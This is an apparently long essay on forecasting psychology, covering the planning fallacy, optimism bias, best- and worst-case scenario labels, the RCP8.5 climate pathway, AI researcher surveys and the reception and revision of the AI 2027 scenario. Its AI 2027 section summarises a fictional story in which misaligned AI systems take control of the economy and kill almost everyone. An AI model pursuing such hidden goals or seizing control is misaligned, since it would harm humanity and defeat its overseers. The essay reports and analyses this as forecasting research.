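An experiment by Buehler and colleagues supports the view that attention matters as well as desire. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Students with no special instructions predicted they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. A second group first recalled that they usually finished such work about a day before the deadline, but they were still too optimistic. A third group also worked out the date they would finish if they followed their usual pattern, and drew on experience to write a plausible scenario in which that happened. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

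That exercise removed the bias, which it should not have done if people simply refused to use unwelcome information. Individual predictions still missed by about as much as those made with no instructions (1.9 days, against 1.8). *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) reports that other attempts to make people think about obstacles led them to predict later dates in some studies but not in others. Wiese and her co-authors suspect that the wish to finish promptly leads people to dismiss the obstacles they have just listed. Hope may well add to the error, but habits of attention could account for much of it, and these experiments cannot measure how much each contributes.

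### Does wanting an outcome make people expect it?

The effect of hope on people's estimates is easier to isolate when they cannot influence the outcome. A runner who badly wants to win may train harder, so she can reasonably raise her estimate of her chances. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) therefore reviews only experiments in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no real control over it.

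They also excluded simple correlations between what people want and what they expect, which are easy to find. Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to. Desire may have shaped those expectations, but some voters may have come to prefer the candidate they thought would win. Others may have heard mostly good things about one man, which would affect both their vote and their forecast.

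The classic experiment is a card game that Rose Marks ran with children in 1951. When one card in ten had a picture, almost half the children expected to draw a picture if it would win them a point, but none did if it would lose them a point. A later study with undergraduates found a much smaller gap, with 61% expecting the marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them.

Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of such games, leaving out Marks's unusually large effect. The answer depended on the question:

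- When participants had to say which outcome would occur, the odds of predicting an outcome were 2.26 times as high if it was desirable (12 samples, 841 people). If half of a group would predict an unwelcome card, about 69% would predict the same card when it was welcome.
- When participants said how likely an outcome was, or how confident they were, desirability made no difference on average (a standardised effect of 0.01, from 9 samples and 286 people).

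Rewards or instructions for accuracy did not significantly weaken the effect on predictions. The effect tended to be largest when the chances of drawing either card were even, so much of it may be a way of breaking ties. Outside games of chance, the reviewers found a small effect on judgments of likelihood (0.20), but it came from only five samples.

This suggests that people choosing among scenarios are swayed more by what they want when they ask which one will happen than when they ask how likely each is. The inference is tentative, because participants in the card games could usually see the true proportions and planners can't.

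Stronger evidence that desire causes optimism outside the laboratory came later, when Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected football fans' predictions over a season. The fans were rewarded for accuracy and received plenty of feedback, but they were as optimistic about their preferred teams after four months as after four weeks. By comparing different preferences and match-ups, the researchers showed that desire was driving the bias. Fans cannot win the match by trying harder, so intention does not explain their optimism.

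### When unbiased people look optimistic

Some critics also doubt the evidence because of how studies measure optimism. Many studies ask people to compare their own risk with the average person's, and most people say bad events are less likely to happen to them. Harris and Hahn (2011) showed in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* that people with no bias can produce this pattern.

Suppose five people in a hundred will get a disease, and a perfect test has told all hundred their results. Asked to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher), 95 people correctly answer −3 and five correctly answer +3. The average is −2.7, which looks like mass optimism although nobody has made a mistake. If the event were rare and good instead, the same arithmetic would make the group look pessimistic. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic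 comparative optimism*, ran five studies that controlled for such artefacts and found no remaining optimism.

A similar argument concerns how people respond to news. In the belief update task, people estimate their risk of a misfortune, learn how common it is, and then estimate their risk again. Earlier studies reported that people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A Pessimistic View of Optimistic Belief Updating*, used simulations to argue that no existing version of the task could test this properly. They then applied several imperfect analyses to their own five experiments and found no evidence of optimistic updating. Discover Magazine's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* highlighted the critics' finding that, as they had predicted, people seemed pessimistic about rare but welcome events.

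One difficulty is deciding what counts as good news. Suppose a woman puts her own risk of burglary at 20% and the average person's at 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. That is worse than her own figure but better than she believed the average to be, so she might sensibly lower her estimate of her own risk. Garrett (2017), who defends the existence of the bias, reports that he and his colleagues addressed this problem by asking people for both figures and classifying the news both ways, and that they found optimistic updating each time. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* compared people's revisions with what probability theory requires and found widespread conservatism, meaning that people revised too little in response to evidence.

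The planning fallacy holds up despite this dispute, because the researchers could check predictions against real dates. The thesis coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived, and a computer logged when students finished the online exercise. But the dispute does weaken the inference that people believe what they want to believe because they are optimistic about many things.

### Does optimism pay for itself?

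Optimism might be worth some loss of accuracy if it made people perform better. A related claim, from conviction narrative theory, is that a convincing story helps people commit to a course of action. Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested whether people believe optimism improves performance and whether it actually does.

People recommend optimism when someone needs motivation, but much less when someone has important decisions to make. In one study, eighty participants read about characters with a known chance of success, such as a woman whose new business had a 65% chance, and said what each character should believe. They recommended a figure 8.2 percentage points too high for characters who needed motivation to work hard, but only 1.9 points too high for characters who had important decisions to make based on their chance of success. The 1.9-point difference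 from the true chance was not statistically significant.

The researchers then raised or lowered people's optimism with made-up feedback and gave them a test. Other participants predicted the results. The table gives average scores.

| Test | Actual: high optimism | Actual: low optimism | Predicted: high optimism | Predicted: low optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% | 46.5% |
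| Mathematics | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% | 54.9% |
| Finding a hidden figure in 12 pictures | 5.6 | 5.3 | 8.1 | 6.1 |

None of the actual differences was statistically significant. But in the picture search, the more optimistic group kept looking for longer, an average of 15.0 minutes compared with 12.4 for the others. Persistence helped them little on such a short test, but it might matter more in a research programme that takes years and fails many times before it succeeds. Tenney and colleagues say it would be reckless to conclude that optimism never helps performance.

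This defence of optimism applies less well to choosing which futures to prepare for, because that is a decision, and the participants in these studies thought that decisions called for accuracy. An organisation can plan from realistic probabilities and encourage its staff afterwards. Realism also did not obviously slow anyone down in the computer exercise, where the students who learned to predict later dates finished at about the same time as everyone else.

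### From student deadlines to institutions

Students' predictions about an essay are a poor guide to those of a government department. Newby-Clark and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to groups, whose leaders and members have motives of their own, or to tasks without deadlines. They also note that some organisations, such as the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, use formal methods to consider several futures. The students wrote their scenarios alone and did not know, when they made their predictions, that anyone would check them. But in an earlier study, Buehler's team told some students that it would check, and those students were just as optimistic, so the lack of scrutiny probably isn't the main reason for the error.

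Some evidence comes from working professionals. A 1970 study that Buehler and colleagues describe found that engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls in power stations would take, and their estimates reflected group judgment. Large construction projects also have a long record of delays, and Wiese and her co-authors report that basing forecasts on the results of comparable past projects has reduced overruns. But delays don't show that anyone believed the original schedule. The promoters of a public project may deliberately understate its cost and duration to win approval, while a student talking to a researcher by telephone has much less reason to understate anything.

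The student research applies most directly to how an institution schedules its own work. An AI company that predicts when its safety team will finish a new method is in much the same position as the thesis students. It has a plan, partial control and a reason to want an early date, and writing a worst-case paragraph may not change that date. A better check would be to ask how long the last few methods took, if the company has comparable ones.

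The evidence applies less directly to predictions about AI as a whole. No single organisation controls how AI develops, so the card games and football matches are a closer comparison, and there are no earlier transitions to advanced AI from which to estimate a typical duration. If desire affects these forecasts, it could make some people's AI timelines too short and other people's too long, because a company selling AI may hope for AGI to arrive early, while a safety researcher who wants more time may hope for it to arrive late.

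## What do best-case, worst-case and good-versus-bad labels do to judgment?

The students who wrote gloomy scenarios about their own work mostly set them aside. Many planners instead receive scenarios that someone else has written and sorted into hopeful and gloomy ones. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, part of an online textbook, describes "best", "middle" and "worst" cases as the usual set. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has similarly used optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it will be to make AI safe. Reading supplied scenarios often makes people more confident in their forecasts, and in one experiment it made the forecasts less accurate. The effect of the labels themselves is unknown, because no published experiment seems to have changed only the label.

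### Two stories about one product

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) asked 68 business students completing a forecasting course to forecast demand for six phones and tablets. For each product, the students saw a graph of the past 20 weeks' demand. They forecast the next week's demand, said how sure they were that the true figure would fall within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make. They could make 750 units in total.

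The products were imaginary. The researchers generated each week's demand at random around a constant average of 125 units, so 125 was always the best forecast. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the figures scatter, was 12.5 units for three of the products and 25 for the others.

One group saw only the graphs. The other two groups also read a hopeful and a gloomy scenario for each product, in either mild or strong language. For one phone, the hopeful scenario described good reviews, a fair price and a possible slight rise in demand. The gloomy one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part, which could halt production and put customers off.

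| | No scenarios | Mild pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecast error (units) | 16.88 | 24.27 | 23.37 |
| Average chance of meeting all demand for a product | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
| Expected total sales (units) | 665.2 | 628.4 | 642.9 |

Both groups given scenarios made errors about 40% larger than the group given none. Strongly worded scenarios did not lead to larger errors than mildly worded ones. A commercial forecasting program that used only the past demand figures had an average error of 10.67.

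The scenarios also led to worse production plans. To find out why, the researchers replaced each student's forecast with the program's, kept the gap between that student's forecast and order, and made every plan use the full 750 units. The groups' plans then no longer differed significantly, which suggests that the students with scenarios planned worse because their forecasts were worse.

In this study, drawing attention to extreme possibilities did not reduce overconfidence, although it is supposed to. The researchers used each student's stated confidence to calculate how much variation in demand the student was assuming. In all three groups, the assumed standard deviation averaged between 5 and 6.5 units, whether the true standard deviation was 12.5 or 25. An assumed standard deviation of 5 corresponds to being about 79% sure that a forecast will be within 5% of actual demand. The correct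 forecast of 125 would be that close only 38% of the time for the steadier products and 20% for the others.

### Which of the two stories did people use?

The students who had scenarios made errors in both directions and did not, on average, forecast too much demand, so optimism had not simply outweighed pessimism. The pattern in their errors became clearer when the researchers compared each forecast with the last point on the graph.

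People who extend a graph by eye tend to give the latest figure too much weight. For the steadier products, when the final figure was 10 units further above the average, forecasts were about 10.6 units higher among students without scenarios and about 15.2 units higher among those with them. Low final figures likewise went with lower forecasts, more so among students with scenarios. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students used the scenario that matched the latest movement and discounted the other. Demand for the phone with the supplier dispute had dropped from 123 to 99 in the final week. The drop was random, but a reader could easily connect it to the dispute.

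The inference is plausible but indirect. Nobody asked the students which scenario they had relied on, and no group read only one scenario or a neutral description of the product. Both scenarios also mentioned reasons demand might change. Reading any such reason might make a random movement look like the start of a trend, even to someone who took both scenarios seriously.

The experiment was also bound to make scenarios look unhelpful, because the researchers generated the demand figures without reference to them. A student who adjusted a forecast for the supplier dispute could only do worse. In a real company, a supplier dispute may well reduce sales, and a manager who knows about it should forecast differently. The result is therefore best read as a warning about scenarios that add little information. The students had no way to tell that their scenarios added none, and they rated them above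 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

The paper calls its scenarios optimistic and pessimistic, or best-case and worst-case, but the students never saw those words because their forms were headed "Scenario A" and "Scenario B". The experiment therefore tested the effect of hopeful and gloomy content, not the effect of labelling a scenario optimistic or pessimistic.

### How one scenario changes the reading of another

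A forecaster can also ask what would follow *if* a scenario came true. The answer shouldn't depend on which other scenarios are being considered. If a supplier dispute would cut sales to 90 units, it would do so whether or not somebody had also written a scenario about good reviews.

A companion study, *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019), reports two experiments on this, with forecasts of product demand and a stock market index. Some people saw one scenario alone and others also saw its opposite. According to *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use* (Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin, 2020), forecasts based on the best case were higher when people had also seen the worst case, and forecasts based on the worst case were lower when people had also seen the best case. People were also more confident in a forecast based on one scenario when they had seen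 both.

This affects planners who build a range from two scenarios, using the forecast under the worst case as the bottom and the forecast under the best case as the top. The range will tend to be wider if the same people see both scenarios than if different people see each one. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so the extra width might make some of them more accurate by accident. But it would come from comparing two stories, so the planner couldn't use it to judge how uncertain the future is.

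If an AI company asked its staff to estimate job losses under both a "best case" and a "worst case", the contrast could push the two estimates further apart than the scenarios justified and make the staff more confident in each. Giving the scenarios to separate groups would avoid the contrast, but each group would then know about only one future.

### More scenarios and more confidence

In *The use of multiple scenarios in sales forecasting*, Schnaars and Topol (1987) gave people past sales figures with an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle-ground scenario, and asked for a single forecast of each sales series. According to Goodwin and colleagues, the scenarios made people more confident but not more accurate.

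Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found a similar rise in confidence for forecasts over much longer periods. Their 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or none about a quantity's future, then forecast that quantity over the next fifty years. The participants were psychology undergraduates, and the quantities included the world's population and Chicago's murder rate, according to Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Reading any scenario raised confidence. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not lower it compared with reading one, even though a main reason for writing more than one is to show that the future could go either way.

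Kuhn and Sniezek measured confidence and uncertainty separately, using ratings for confidence and, for uncertainty, partly the ranges people gave around their forecasts. The number and type of scenarios affected uncertainty. Someone who reads scenarios may feel she understands the subject better, and so trust her forecast more, while still accepting that the answer could lie anywhere in a wide range. The range is more useful than the confidence rating for planning because it determines how large a reserve to hold.

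An experiment by Paul Schoemaker in 1993 seems to contradict the rise in confidence. His business students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues suggest this may be because Schoemaker had no control group and because his students were forecasting familiar matters they had chosen themselves, such as a company's profit margin. Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that, in the studies they reviewed, confidence rose when researchers supplied the alternative scenarios and fell when participants wrote their own, perhaps because people find their own alternatives more believable. These explanations overlap, and separating them would take an experiment that gave some people the scenarios that others had written.

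When a set has three scenarios, readers may also take the middle one as the forecast and largely ignore the other two. Goodwin and colleagues mention this risk and left a middle scenario out of their own experiment so that attention would go to the extremes. It is reasonable to suspect that readers favour the middle, but these experiments did not test this by comparing the same pair of scenarios with and without a middle one. Even without a middle scenario, the students didn't weigh both extremes, since they seem to have chosen between them based on the latest data point.

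The middle scenario is also not necessarily the most likely. In the earlier example of plans A and B, continued progress was the middle future, but slow progress was more likely. Writers often create the middle story by choosing a point about halfway between two extremes they have already picked. If they had picked a more dramatic "best case", the middle would have moved too, even though the world had not changed.

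### Has anyone tested the label alone?

A proper test of these labels would be simple, but no published experiment appears to have run one with scenarios of the future. Researchers would give everyone the same scenarios, word for word, and randomly vary the headings. Some people would see "Scenario A" and "Scenario B", others "best case" and "worst case", and others headings that describe what happens, such as "supplier dispute". The researchers would then compare the groups' forecasts and plans.

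The label "worst case" could change judgment in at least two ways. It might lead readers to dismiss a scenario as far-fetched. It also implies that nothing worse will happen, and a reader who believes this will not prepare for anything worse. That can be a serious mistake, because reality can be worse than a planner's worst case, as it was for many of the thesis students. The two effects would need different remedies, so it would be useful to know which is stronger.

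In a later study, Önkal and colleagues gave each of 118 people a demand graph, a statistical model's forecast, and one scenario headed "Best-case scenario" or "Worst-case scenario". Participants' forecasts differed depending on whether the scenario was hopeful or gloomy and how strongly it was worded. But the headings always matched the tone of the text, so they may have had no effect of their own.

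Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, varied one word in the instructions to participants, not a label on a scenario. They showed 264 graduates diagrams of the forces that drive British house prices and deaths from COVID-19, then asked them for a high and a low figure for a later date. They asked one group for "probable" figures, another for "plausible" ones and another for "surprising" ones.

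The current median house price was £264,244, and the average gap between the high and low figures was about £76,000 with the word "probable", £91,000 with "plausible" and £193,000 with "surprising". "Surprising" also produced the widest gap for COVID-19 deaths, but those answers varied so much that a few enormous ones probably inflated the average. In a closing questionnaire, participants understood "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way. This is a problem for a common method of scenario planning, whose users ask for "plausible" extremes because they believe the word stretches people's thinking further than "probable" does.

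One word can therefore change the range that people write down. This doesn't necessarily mean they changed their minds about the future, because someone asked for a surprising figure will naturally supply one. The experiment also didn't ask them to prepare for anything.

Researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of good-versus-bad framing in economics, where they can present the same forecast in a positive or negative tone. Koenings (2021) reports a survey experiment with a representative sample of 3,000 people in Germany during the pandemic. Some saw a plain expert forecast of economic growth, some saw the same forecast as newspapers had framed it, and others saw no forecast. The positive newspaper framing raised support for the government's pandemic policy, but the plain forecast did not. The effect was especially strong among people who had been pessimistic about the economy.

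Tone does not always move forecasts in the expected direction. In *The Psychology of Economic Narratives*, Zubiel, Lipowski and colleagues (2025) asked 254 Polish students to forecast inflation before and after receiving commentary on it. The commentary contained the same information in either a reassuring or an alarmist tone. The researchers expected alarm to push forecasts up, but forecasts fell after the alarmist commentary and rose after the reassuring one. Perhaps the students distrusted a commentator who seemed to be trying to sway them. Until somebody repeats the result, it mainly shows that communicators cannot count on a hopeful tone to produce hopeful forecasts.

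### When a high-end scenario is called "business as usual"

Climate researchers have long disputed how to label a scenario called RCP8.5. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere would trap in 2100 compared with pre-industrial times. The scenario describes a world with a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no new climate policy. It was the highest of four pathways that modellers prepared for the IPCC's fifth assessment of climate science, and was near the top of the range from earlier studies that assumed no climate policy.

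Many researchers and journalists nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Keywan Riahi and colleagues had also used the phrase in the paper that presented the pathway (2011). Most readers take "business as usual" to mean what will happen if nobody changes course, so they read it as a forecast. A study of flooding or crop failure under RCP8.5 then seems to describe where the world is heading, even if the researchers chose the pathway to see what extreme warming would do.

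In a 2020 *Nature* commentary, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to calling the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual". They argued that existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5, and that the coal use it assumed had become increasingly implausible. They wanted scientists to keep using the scenario but present it as an unlikely, high-risk future alongside more realistic ones.

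Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the pathway the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it, and argued that it remained a useful guide to the middle of the century. Warming depends on total emissions, so a scenario can project it accurately even if its assumptions about coal are wrong. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended heavily on emissions from deforestation and other land use, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling below the pathway. Another argument for keeping RCP8.5 is that warming could release more carbon, for instance from thawing permafrost, and raise concentrations above what human emissions alone would produce. The IPCC's sixth assessment, in 2021, judged emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 unlikely.

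Much of this disagreement is about emissions, and renaming the pathway would not settle it. But the two sides were closer on whether the pathway is worth studying than on what to call it. An engineer designing a sea wall may want to know what happens at nearly 5°C of warming, even if the chance is small. An economist estimating the benefits of a new climate policy needs a realistic picture of the world without that policy, and will overstate the benefits by using RCP8.5 instead.

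Climate modellers also had a technical reason to choose RCP8.5, since strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather. The history therefore doesn't prove that the label made the pathway popular. Renaming it "worst case" would also be misleading, because the climate could respond more strongly to emissions than models predict. A descriptive name, such as "high coal use, no new policy", would leave readers to ask how likely that was.

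### What a scale from good to bad leaves out

AI futures differ in many ways, but a scale of desirability combines these differences into one measure. Progress can be fast or slow. The systems may or may not do what their makers intend. The gains can go to a few owners or to most people, and governments can cooperate or compete. Even with only two settings each, these four features give 16 possible futures. Someone asked to rank them from bad to good might put the following three invented futures together, somewhere in the middle.

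| Future | Speed | Safety | Gains | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated boom | Fast | Systems behave as intended | Go to a few firms | Compete |
| Shared but fragile | Fast | Serious failures are common | Spread widely | Cooperate |
| Slow and divided | Slow | Failures are rare | Spread widely | Compete |

Preparing for the concentrated boom would require work on taxation and competition law, while preparing for the fragile future would require better testing and ways to shut down a failing system. These preparations would have little in common, so a government that had planned only for a "mixed" outcome wouldn't know which to pay for.

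The features can vary separately and still be related. Competition between governments could speed up development and leave less time for safety testing, so some of the 16 combinations are more likely than others. A good scenario set would explain these links, but a ranking hides them because a future's position doesn't show what caused what.

Fast progress may please a patient waiting for a new treatment and alarm a safety researcher whose methods are not ready. If the two argue about whether a scenario is "optimistic", they may never discover that they agree about what happens in it.

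A single scale is useful because anyone choosing between plans must eventually compare their results. Expected cost served this purpose for plans A and B, but it measured how each plan performed in each future, not how pleasant the future was. A fairly pleasant future can matter a great deal to the choice if one plan does much better there than another, while a dreadful future is irrelevant if every available plan does equally badly in it. Sorting futures by desirability before looking at the plans can therefore direct attention to the wrong futures.

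### Researchers who expect both extremes

Many AI researchers cannot be classed simply as optimists or pessimists. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 who had published at leading conferences or journals. The researchers divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run outcome from AI that outperforms humans, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

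About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of everyone who answered (0.68 × 0.48 = 0.33), gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

An average would hide this. Suppose the five outcomes score +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. A researcher who is certain of a neutral outcome has an average of 0. So does one who gives 40% to extremely good, 20% to neutral and 40% to extremely bad:

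0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × (−2) = 0

The label "neutral about AI" can be applied both to someone who has no reason to spend anything on preventing a catastrophe and to someone who has a very strong reason to. It therefore omits the only fact that matters when deciding whether to spend on prevention. Journalists often ask researchers for a single "probability of doom", which gives the chance of catastrophe but leaves out the other possible outcomes. Two people who both answer 10% may disagree completely about the other 90%.

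The survey's figures are rough. Most invited researchers did not reply, and those who did may have had stronger views than the rest. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to advanced AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. The answers also predate three years of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent panel, described earlier, also expected a mixture of good and bad effects.

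The public can also hold mixed views of AI, at least about its dangers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested critics' frequent complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, emphasised its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

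In these experiments, alarming headlines about an AI takeover did not make readers worry less about harms such as fraud or job losses. This is evidence against the idea that attention to one bad future must reduce attention to another. However, headlines are much shorter than scenarios, and the experiments measured worry rather than decisions about what to prepare for.

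## How did a detailed AI scenario come to be read as a prediction?

Readers can take a dated story as a forecast even when its authors think the date will probably prove too early, as happened with *AI 2027*. Its authors published probabilities alongside the story and have kept revising them publicly, so anyone can compare what they believed with what readers took from it.

### One path, two endings

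*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain from mid-2025. Its AI systems become good at writing software and then speed up AI research. Early in 2027 they come close to automating coding, and China steals OpenBrain's leading model. By the end of that year the systems have improved themselves into superintelligence, meaning they are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AI is misaligned, and a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down.

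In the "race" ending, the committee continues, and the AIs gradually gain control of the economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months on a safer design, which works.

The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said they added a second ending to show what success might look like, and because a single ending might have made them seem more confident than they were. They also tried to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, but couldn't make the international politics believable.

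Giving a scenario two endings protects against false confidence less than it seems to. The endings differ in whether humanity survives, but they share every event up to the committee's vote, so a reader can give weight to both and still treat superhuman AI in 2027 as settled.

### What the authors claimed

Kokotajlo and colleagues did mean the story as a prediction of a kind. In the foreword, they call it their "best guess" and give their goal as "predictive accuracy", but also call it "one of many possible futures". In the PDF edition, they warn that "much of this is guesswork". They never claimed to be confident about the year. In the original first footnote, they warned that their medians for AGI were later than the story's date, and the AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* now give the range as 2028 to 2035.

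Lifland told AXRP that the team chose what it thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, and then had to fill in details that were each improbable. He recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AIs have in the story. The team kept the date at 2027 partly because changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting.

### Why the most likely year was probably too early

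Suppose a forecaster in 2025 gives these invented probabilities for the arrival of AGI:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031–2035 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 8% | 18% | 14% | 11% | 9% | 20% (4% a year) | 20% |
| Running total | 8% | 26% | 40% | 51% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. If this forecaster has to set a story in one year, 2027 is most likely to be right. But the forecaster also thinks there is a 74% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

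A forecaster who quotes the mode one year and the median the next can also seem to have changed their mind. Someone who hears "2027" and then "2029" will probably conclude that the forecast has slipped by two years, even if every number in the table is the same.

Writing a story one step at a time can make it faster still. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something drastic happens. In any given month it probably won't, so a writer who always picks the likeliest next step will leave it out. Over the 32 months from May 2025 to December 2027, however, the chance of at least one such event is:

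1 − 0.97³² = 0.62, or 62%

The team tried to avoid this problem, but Lifland thinks it probably should have included more surprises. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a similar criticism when the story came out. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he compared the method to the planning fallacy. Wars, scandals and new laws can slow AI down more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up, so a story without shocks will tend to show AI advancing too fast. He predicted that people would look back on the story as too fast, and wished the team had warned of this more prominently.

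### How readers described it

Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people read the story, including the American vice president, JD Vance, though we can't infer from this whether he took it as a forecast. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended it on the story's website as a "scenario-type prediction", but added that nobody has a crystal ball.

Newspapers were less careful. When the authors published longer timelines around the end of 2025, *Inc* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". Even in the race ending, humanity survives until 2030. Besides the false impression of confidence mentioned earlier, the AI Futures Project found two further errors in such articles:

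- *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old modal year with newer figures based on medians, which made the change look larger than it was.
- The same four papers attributed a forecast on the project's website to Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, although it used Lifland's estimates, which were longer.

The project accepted some responsibility because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. In November 2025, it had already added a paragraph to the story's foreword explaining that 2027 was only the most likely year. Lifland also thinks the title made people focus on the date more than the team had expected.

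### Does the modelling make the story look too certain?

The story came with long appendices, including the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), which estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. A computational physicist who went through the code in 2025 argued that the appendices made a speculative story look like rigorous research.

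His main target was a curve for the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters started from tasks of 15 minutes and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. They gave roughly 40% probability to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then add up to a finite period:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

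On this curve, AI can handle tasks of any length in under four years, regardless of the starting point, even if today's AI could manage only tasks lasting a few nanoseconds. The critic also drew six curves that arguably fitted the 11 available data points, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from in less than a year to never.

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid him $500 for finding mistakes, but replied that superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. They argued that progress may well speed up, because someone who can do a year-long project needs few new skills for a two-year one. They also defended using judgment where data were missing, and called their model the least bad one available. Lifland conceded that they had not stated prominently in the appendix how much they relied on such judgment. He hesitated to add a warning because some readers might dismiss the forecast altogether.

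No experiment has tested whether the appendices made readers of *AI 2027* more confident. Such an effect would be unsurprising, because in the experiments described earlier, reading scenarios tended to raise people's confidence, and added detail could make an outcome seem more likely. The authors' caveats show that they were uncertain, but they don't settle how readers responded, since readers could easily forget a footnote and remember the title.

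The better defence offered for *AI 2027* is that a concrete story exposes assumptions that a vague one would hide. Some evidence supports this. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the story's numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the figure was roughly 70% to 90%, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The August review also recorded clear misses. China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the story predicted, and a survey showed less public attention to AI than expected.

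Another assumption was that one company would dominate the American race. By early 2026 several companies were close together, so the AI Futures Project wrote *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a new scenario in which two rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month. The team had offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones other people wrote. A wider set might have made it harder to treat the team's own story as the only one.

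### How the dates moved

The authors' forecasts moved later for most of a year, then earlier again. The AI Futures Project lists these median dates for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
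| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) contributed to the delay by putting the full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had, largely because it projected less help from AI in the meantime. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

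The largest change came in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the story. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

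So by November the forecast had returned to the year that newspapers in January had described the authors as abandoning. This doesn't vindicate the original curve, because the new forecast rests mainly on METR's estimate. The change also exposes a weakness in the newer model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given a probability of under 4% to so large a speed-up by November. A good forecaster can be surprised this much once, but overconfidence would also produce such a surprise.

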